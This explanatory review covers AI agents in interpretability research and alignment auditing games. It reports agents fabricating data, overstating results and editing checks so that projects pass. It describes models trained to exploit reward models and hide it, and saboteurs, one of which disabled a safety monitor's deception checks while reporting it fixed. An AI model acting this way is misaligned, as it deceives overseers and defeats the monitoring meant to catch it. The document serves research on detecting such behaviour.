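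An agent can also make mistakes without lowering its score. In the same report, the agent wrote that the head encodes structure rather than the identity of a name, although its logit-lens results showed the head's output promoting one name with a probability near 1. It also claimed, without testing it, that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense". GPT-5 only had to pick the closest of six descriptions, so neither statement would necessarily affect the score.

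### Answers that the model already knew

Claude may also have known some of the answers beforehand. The researchers asked it about the indirect-object circuit without letting it search the web or run experiments. It correctly listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous token heads by layer and number, and the only heads it got wrong were two extra ones it listed as duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, recalled the circuit less accurately. It credited the work to Anthropic and said a negative name mover suppresses the wrong name, when that head lowers the score of the right one.

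Claude could recite much of the original paper's answer, but its ordinary output didn't make this obvious. It never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the paper's terms, and still made mistakes. Someone who read only its reports could easily have mistaken the correct explanations for discoveries.

A model can also guess well without remembering anything. Claude did not recognise the box task but outlined an algorithm broadly like the published one. Researchers have explained only a few circuits in detail, and these mostly involve familiar operations such as copying a word or finding an earlier position, so a plausible guess has a good chance of being right.

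To see how much Claude relied on its experiments, the researchers corrupted the results before it saw them. They mixed each result $r$ with a randomly shuffled version $\tilde r$:

$$r_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha\,\tilde r$$

The agent receives the true result at $\alpha = 0$ and only the shuffled one at $\alpha = 1$. Accuracy on the indirect-object circuit hardly changed at low noise levels but dropped sharply once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. The fixed pipeline showed the same pattern, so memory alone cannot explain the performance of either.

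The stable accuracy at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, because it could come from memory or Claude might have found the real pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the right name, and shuffling moves this 80% to a random word. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the right name and the random word each get roughly 40%. The random word changes from prompt to prompt but the right name gets its 40% every time, so anyone who compares ten prompts can still find the pattern.

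The drop at high noise levels also doesn't show that memory contributed nothing. Claude could have remembered the possible roles and used the experiments only to decide which one fit a particular head. A more direct test would be to tell the agent that it is studying a name mover but give it the results for an induction head, so that the answer from memory would differ from the one the evidence supports.

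### Swapping the weights of two heads

The researchers also proposed a test that needs no expert labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. The researchers exchanged the weights behind the heads' queries and keys (KQ) separately from those behind their values and outputs (OV), and defined the distance between two heads as

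$$d(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\Big)$$

JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the next-token probabilities change and is zero if they don't. The researchers averaged the distances over 40 prompts.

A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

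$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, the score is 0.67. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the average scores for each way of grouping the heads:

| Circuit | Random | Experts | Agent | Fixed pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
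| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The greater-than task is missing, presumably because its eight heads form a single group. On the other tasks, both automatic methods beat random grouping, and the experts did best or tied for best. The experts' advantage is clearest on the box task, which is surprising because many of the heads in that task did not fit their published descriptions. The experts may have grouped the heads sensibly but described the groups badly.

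The test cannot detect that kind of mistake because it doesn't use the descriptions. A group of name movers would get the same score if someone called them verb detectors. Two heads can also seem interchangeable just because neither has much effect on the model's output. The experts' own scores are low, so even heads that people consider equivalent are often poor substitutes for each other.

A more modest use is to run an agent several times and keep its most coherent grouping. The best grouping of the acronym heads scored 0.30, while the experts' grouping scored 0.16. Across runs, higher-scoring groupings agreed more closely with the experts' in four of the five circuits. In Pythia-160M there was practically no relationship between score and agreement, so the most coherent grouping may not be the right one.

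### Circuits made from known programs

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided doubtful labels and famous circuits by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had made from short programs. A compiler turns each program into network weights, and further training makes the weights look more natural while keeping each part of the program in a known component. Khan and colleagues used the programs to write descriptions of all 163 components. They left out two indirect-object networks because a language model might have memorized the answer.

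One of the networks computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Given "c, x, a", it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP layer in the first block marks every "x", and an attention head in the next block averages these marks over all positions so far.

The agent, HYVE, receives the list of components and five input-output examples. It observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the test fails, it proposes another, up to a limit of three. On the MLP layer in this example, HYVE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the output for "x" was very different from the outputs for other letters, which were all similar. It then patched in the output for "c" where the token was "x", and vice versa. The network responded almost exactly as if the token had changed, so HYVE correctly concluded that the layer detects "x".

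HYVE also assigns each component one of five role tags, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a property or "aggregator" for one that combines several positions. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
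| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because Qwen did only slightly better than a simple rule that requires no experiments. The rule tags every MLP layer as a "mapper" and every attention head as an "aggregator". It would be right 64% of the time, since 72 of the 120 MLP layers are mappers and 32 of the 43 attention heads are aggregators.

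The five examples may be enough to reveal the task, so the task scores don't measure circuit analysis alone. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed sequence of stages. Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HYVE did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 cases it only observed activations, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

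The description scores are the best measure of whether an agent understood the components. Two language models rated each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower rating counted. Their ratings agreed well with human judges' ratings on a sample. The best model scored 0.59, so even it often got important details wrong.

Most failures arose after the agent had formed a hypothesis. On a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini nearly always followed from their observations, but their plans for testing them were weaker. In one case, an agent claimed that the averaging head in the "x" network attends mainly to positions with an "x", when it actually attends evenly to all positions. The agent planned to ablate the head and see whether the fraction changed. That test would show that the head matters, but not which positions it attends to.

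Human raters judged GPT-5.4's tests the best, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were less informative. Agents also confused array dimensions or misused the software library, and often ran out of attempts before settling on a hypothesis. Better tools might prevent many of the coding errors but would not make the experiments more informative.

The tests still helped. Without the validation stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 75% to 65% with Claude and from 83% to 69% with Gemini. With GPT-5.4 it fell only from 63% to 60%, perhaps because so many of its tests had failed to run. The full benchmark cost about $148 with Claude and $34 with Gemini, or $1.76 and $0.40 per circuit, but the average circuit had only two components.

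### Adding three numbers in Llama 3

Networks made from programs are tidier than ordinary language models, so Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a circuit in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The circuit, which other researchers had localised in 2025, adds three numbers in prompts such as "12+30+7=". Khan and colleagues selected ten components and worked out their roles with their own interventions. They deliberately included four that can look important but that the model hardly needs.

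Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got only one right and seven wrong.

Gemini often treated a logit-lens signal as proof that a component affects the answer. A component's output can resemble the answer even if removing the component makes no difference, for example because other components already determine the answer. With only ten components, the gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance. Gemini's result is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that a good score on small constructed networks doesn't reliably predict performance on a large one.

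### Agents in everyday research

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of work with Scribe, the start-up's research agent. In one test, Goodfire gave Scribe a sparse autoencoder for Evo 2, a model of DNA, and the genome of a bacterium, and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe found a feature for the genes that code for ribosomal RNA, which researchers had already described in the Evo 2 paper. This shows that an agent can find something researchers care about when given a very vague request, although Goodfire does not report whether it checked if Scribe remembered the feature from the paper.

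Agents' broad knowledge helps with this kind of work. An agent recognises the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA as the signals that end a gene's protein-coding sequence, which a machine-learning specialist might miss. Agents also proposed good follow-up experiments, and several could explore the same question in parallel. Goodfire counts agreement between them as replication, but agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes.

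Scribe's errors tended to make results look better than they were. An agent that could not get a dataset might make up data and plot the trend it expected. Agents described weak classification results as "meaningful signal", emphasised the one input in a hundred that worked, and accepted 100% accuracy that was due to a bug. Goodfire gives no error rates, so it is unclear how common these problems were.

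Programming agents can run tests to check their work, but no equivalent test shows whether a research conclusion is true. Goodfire therefore has other language models criticise the agent's work during an experiment or afterwards. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. People still have to check the results, and Goodfire considers their time the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run.

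### An agent that reruns the experiments

In a 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan argued that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), he and four co-authors tested whether an agent could do some of the reviewing.

The MechEvalAgent system checks the plan, the code and the final report against a list of yes-or-no questions. It also repeats the experiments from the plan and code without access to the report, so it cannot copy the conclusions. A separate agent compares the new results with the original ones. Finally, the system tests whether the findings hold for new prompts or another model.

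Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 projects. In ten, an agent had tried to reproduce known results, and in another ten it had investigated open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were published projects by people. More than 90% of the 30 had at least one reproducibility problem. The human projects passed 79% of the checks and the agents' projects about 75%, so faulty research is not limited to agents. But none of the agents' projects passed the check for error bars or another suitable measure of uncertainty, while 60% of the human ones did.

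In the worst cases, reports contradicted their own results. An agent that tried to reproduce the indirect-object circuit concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But its circuit reproduced −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. In a project on acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72, so the selection happened to make the result look worse, but a reader of the report could not have known that.

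Human experts checked the same projects with the same questions and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others, and its answers agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time. When it could not run the code, agreement fell to about 45%. Running the code also sometimes cleared an agent of blame. One expert criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without explanation, but the code showed that the agent switched only after another model had failed to load.

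Some of the 51 extra problems may not be real, because Bai and colleagues counted a check as failed if any of three runs failed it. This rule finds more problems but also produces more false alarms. The three experts rated the system's judgements highly, but they had co-written the paper, and each project was checked by only one of them. Independent reviewers would give stronger evidence.

MechEvalAgent also made some of the mistakes it was meant to catch. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to make a project pass. Stricter instructions nearly stopped this, but it still occasionally altered code it should have copied exactly. Tan acknowledged in his talk that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an evaluator like this.

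The system usually checked an agent's project in under 30 minutes. People took an average of one hour to check an attempt to reproduce known results and 2.3 hours to check a project on an open question. If agents completed ten open-ended projects a day, checking them by hand would take 23 hours, or about a full day's work for three people.

### What to check in an agent's report

Someone who cannot repeat everything can start with checks that need only the report and the code, and leave new experiments until last:

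1. Match every claimed experiment to code and saved output. Tan describes agents that claimed ablations their code did not contain. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list it had started from.
2. Compare each conclusion with the numbers and with a random baseline. In a project on unanswerable questions, an agent claimed to have found an important circuit, although removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.
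3. Find out which examples a number covers, and how many attempts the agent made. One agent reported an effect of +0.13 for a whole set of multilingual tasks, when it came from translation alone. A human expert noticed this and MechEvalAgent did not.
4. Look for failed and unfinished tests. If HYVE has no supported hypothesis after three attempts, it keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation. A reader needs to know that the explanation never passed a test.
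5. Investigate results that look too good. If accuracy is 100%, check that the data are real and that the answer has not leaked into the input.
6. Ask whether the main experiment could have proved the explanation wrong. It should intervene on the model, and the most plausible rival explanation should predict a different result.
7. Ask the same language model for the answer in a new session, without any experiments. If it already knows or can guess the answer, repeat the analysis with the component's name hidden or on a less familiar circuit.
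8. Run the code again from the original files, then test the explanation on prompts that the agent has not seen. Write down the expected results first, so that nobody can adjust the explanation to fit them.

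## Searching a model for a hidden objective

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has objectives that its developers never intended. The agents in the circuit studies were given a behaviour to explain, but an auditor starts without knowing what to look for, or whether there is anything to find. If an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is harmless or the auditor missed something. Researchers therefore practise with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a flaw and another group has to find it without knowing how the first group trained the model.

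### A model trained to exploit its grader

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chatbots with the help of a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's answers. The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, even for bad answers. The researchers planted it as follows:

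1. They made up 52 errors that reward models might make, and trained Haiku on documents that presented these errors as fact. According to one of them, reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette.
2. They trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the 52 errors.
3. They trained it never to admit why it did so, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

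Haiku then exploited errors it had only read about. The only thing the 52 behaviours have in common is that Haiku had learned reward models favour them. The researchers could therefore be confident that it was pursuing the score and had not just picked up 47 separate habits.

Four teams investigated the model, three of them with a representative sample of its training data. After an open investigation, each team was told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with training data succeeded and the fourth failed. In the best-performing team, one researcher found the decisive documents after 90 minutes. The remaining work was easy because the documents described the errors and the model would list them if asked what it knew about reward models.

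That researcher used a sparse autoencoder. They gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one that responded to training documents about errors in reward models. The experimenters later found the documents just as well by using the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The sparse autoencoder method had at first seemed to extract knowledge that the model was hiding, but similarity in topic was enough to find the documents, since both they and the sentence are about AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

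The sparse autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the investigation started from the behaviour. A semantic search for a chocolate omelette returns other recipes, but the features active while Haiku wrote the recipe included some for errors in reward models, alongside features for cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model features on and off and confirmed that these features caused Haiku to add the chocolate. This is the game's best evidence for interpretability, though the researchers already knew the answer when they ran the test. Someone who didn't know it would have had to notice the right features among those for cooking.

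Questioning the model also produced clues. Haiku rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors started its answer with a fake private note, it sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models. The researchers had trained it to keep the secret only in its role as the assistant, so when it also wrote the user's messages, the "user" eventually asked directly about the secret.

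Anthropic calls access to the training data crucial, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. Only one team worked without the data, and it may have failed for other reasons. A real model's training data might also lack a small set of documents that explains everything.

### Agents in the same game

An agent can replay the game from scratch as often as necessary, unlike a person who has learned the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported on an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search and analyse its training data, and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, the agent won 13% of the time. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings in an outer loop raised the success rate to 42%.

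It is worth comparing this gain with what repetition alone could achieve. If each run succeeds independently with a probability of 13%, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^n$$

This is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. So four runs would match the pooled result if someone could always recognise the right answer among them. If the researchers pooled ten or more, either the runs tended to make the same mistakes or the outer loop often failed to pick out the correct finding.

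Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning, much as they had been for the human teams. The success rates may overstate how well the agent would do in a new game, because the researchers used this one both to develop and to test it, although they took precautions against overfitting.

People probably did better. All three human teams with training data succeeded, which would happen only about 7% of the time if each had a 42% chance. But a team of people isn't equivalent to a set of pooled runs, and nobody matched the hours they spent. Anthropic also reports that agents sometimes lost track of their own progress in a long investigation, which a person would be unlikely to do. A tool that helps an agent may therefore be less useful to a person, and vice versa.

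Anthropic built two other agents for narrower tasks. One wrote a test for a behaviour from a description of it, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel to provoke bad behaviour. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours but also produced many transcripts that merely looked concerning, and a person had to review them.

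### Tools that work alone but do not help an agent

One game with one model gives little evidence about which tools are useful in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or flattery reserved for Anthropic researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from invented documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained all of the models not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that explicitly penalised confessions.

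The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name up to ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of target and tools, more than 11,000 in all.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
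| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second model writing the inputs | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's answer, with a second model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

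The tools in the top half of the table don't use the network's internals. The five tools that do, which include sparse autoencoders, helped with only some models. For models with the weaker training against confessing, they raised the success rate on average from 40.2% to 46.9% if the models had learned from documents, but made almost no difference if the models had learned from conversations. For models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

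Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent. They ran a tool on a target and asked a language model whether the output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools passed this test but didn't help the agent. The audit transcripts suggest three reasons.

The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the audits where it was available. When it could start the target's answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have used anyway. This explains why the same technique was worth up to 23 points more when a second model automatically supplied many varied inputs.

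Misleading output also distracted the agent from better ideas. A target steered towards honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. When the agent had read summaries from Petri, it questioned the target about a third as often as without them, and in half of these audits it tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behaviours.

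The agent also sometimes saw the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The sparse autoencoder results included a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

The sparse autoencoder's most impressive result was with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in only one of 16 audits without additional tools, but in eight with the sparse autoencoder. This somewhat overstates how well the tool works, because the model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools. Text completion with generated inputs did better than the sparse autoencoder, identifying the scepticism in 15 of 16 audits.

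On AuditBench's hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, nine of the 12 tools made the agent perform worse, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 points. This doesn't refute Barez and colleagues, who expect that a model would struggle to hide deception from a sufficiently capable agent with a variety of tools. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may need less help using their tools.

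### An audit by a person and an agent together

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026) tested a combination of manual and automatic analysis in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign versions. Petri tested all five in simulated tasks and conversations, starting from about 700 instructions, and produced about 2,100 transcripts with summaries and scores. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

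Bowman classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 3% of the time. Bowman put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models. In one incriminating transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It stopped the monitor from checking for deception or self-preservation, then reported that the problem was fixed.

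Petri's overall reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but this information got lost when the software combined thousands of summaries, because even the benign versions often behaved strangely. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A program could also put those transcripts at the top of its report, so the result doesn't prove that the task required a person. The researchers note that Petri would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released Sonnet 4.5.

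These saboteurs did not try to evade the audit. Subtle sabotage that looks like honest mistakes would be much harder to detect. Catching it might require comparing average performance over many tasks, which the researchers had not seen their agents do effectively. The audit also examined only what the models wrote and did, not their circuits or features.

| Auditor | What it had to work with | Time or length | Result |
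|---|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Haiku and a sample of its training data | 90 minutes to the key documents in the best team | 3 of 3 succeeded |
| One human team | Haiku without the training data | not reported | failed |
| Investigator agent | Haiku, its training data, interpretability tools | not reported | 13%, or 42% pooled |
| AuditBench agent | Llama, chat, at most one additional tool | 25,000 tokens | 22–58%, depending on the tool |
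| Petri alone | Five versions of Sonnet | about 2,100 transcripts | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Bowman with Petri | The results from Petri | 2 hours | 5 of 5 models classified |

Only the first four rows concern a search for an unknown flaw. Bowman knew that the flaw was sabotage and had to decide which models had it, a much easier task. The last two rows are the fairest comparison between an agent and a person, but the person started with the agent's work.

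Agents can clearly cover more than people can. Nobody could hold 2,100 conversations in two hours, and Bowman couldn't have read all of them either. Agents can also repeat an investigation indefinitely, which people can't, but within a single run they tended to stick with their first idea or forget what they had already done.

People seem better at choosing which lead to follow. In the Haiku game, a researcher browsed features until one looked suspicious and immediately understood what it meant, whereas the AuditBench agent ignored a feature that described the problem fairly directly. These are only a few selected cases, though, and the fourth human team presumably followed poor leads too.

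There is hardly any evidence about false alarms. Of these three games, only the sabotage game included models without a planted flaw, and it had only two. Even Bowman thought these two might be saboteurs, partly because one had written a misleading report when acting as a monitor. In AuditBench, every model had a hidden behaviour, and the agent could name nine wrong ones without penalty. Someone using such an agent on a real model would have to check all ten suspicions and might find that none was true.

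### Judging interpretability by what it helps people do

Researchers can use auditing games to test whether any interpretability method helps someone find a flaw, and whether a simpler method would have done as well. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind thinks the field should mostly judge itself this way. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up its ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and which researchers can score today.

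The Google DeepMind team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only if these fail. It still supports exploring out of curiosity, but advises setting a time limit and using a proxy task to check whether the exploration led to anything useful. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested, in which a simple change to the activations was more effective than complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems think, and considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

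The audits provide some support for this approach. Without the comparison with semantic search, the 90-minute discovery would have looked like proof that sparse autoencoders can uncover a model's hidden objective. Finding the hidden opposition to AI regulation in half of the audits would also have looked like an excellent result if it had not been compared with text completion.

But a proxy task is only useful if it resembles the real problem, and planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Developers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model on a small amount of material about a single subject, which can leave clear traces in the model's activations. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian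 food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into the data for a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding it afterwards.

The training method greatly affected how easily the tools revealed a quirk, even though the models behaved similarly. The realistic method often made the quirk harder to find, and training a second model on the first one's answers made it much harder still. But no ranking of the other training methods held for every quirk, tool and type of model, so a researcher can't simply adjust an auditing score for the training method. These models had only about a billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the differences would be as large in bigger ones.

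In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that models had picked up in ordinary training, rather than planted flaws. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When an agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 answers. The agent found thousands of such cases, at about $1–2 each with Claude Opus.

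A second agent then predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It read the original conversation and, in some conditions, could use one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), or a similar system that describes an activation in words. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here, and this held for agents from three companies. Karvonen was also the lead author of the paper on activation oracles, so there is no obvious reason to suspect bias against the tools.

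The experiment leaves out an important use of interpretability, because the agent could read activations but not change them. Changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. It therefore couldn't run a test like the researchers' with the chocolate omelette, where they switched features off to see whether the chocolate disappeared. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never how the two were related. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions made the causal link explicit in only 0.6% of cases.

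Both studies give reason not to rely on existing auditing games, but they don't count against proxy tasks in general, because it took another measurable task to show that success in the games doesn't carry over to natural behaviour. Someone who had only studied the tools' descriptions might never have noticed, since many of them sound plausible.

Another objection to the pragmatic approach is that useful understanding may take longer than a proxy task allows. The manual work on induction in toy models would have been useless in an audit, but it later explained the "Sally" prediction where the attribution graph couldn't. Nanda's team would allow such a project as exploration, so the disagreement is mostly about how long researchers should continue without a measurable result. One success can't settle that, because nobody counts the deep studies that led to nothing.

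In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. Yogesh also warns that a system that puts activations into words can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. People therefore have to establish how reliable an AI explainer is before they trust its reports. Asking the explainer how sure it is may not be enough. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four activation oracles on models with known secret words, and one oracle's average confidence figure was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.
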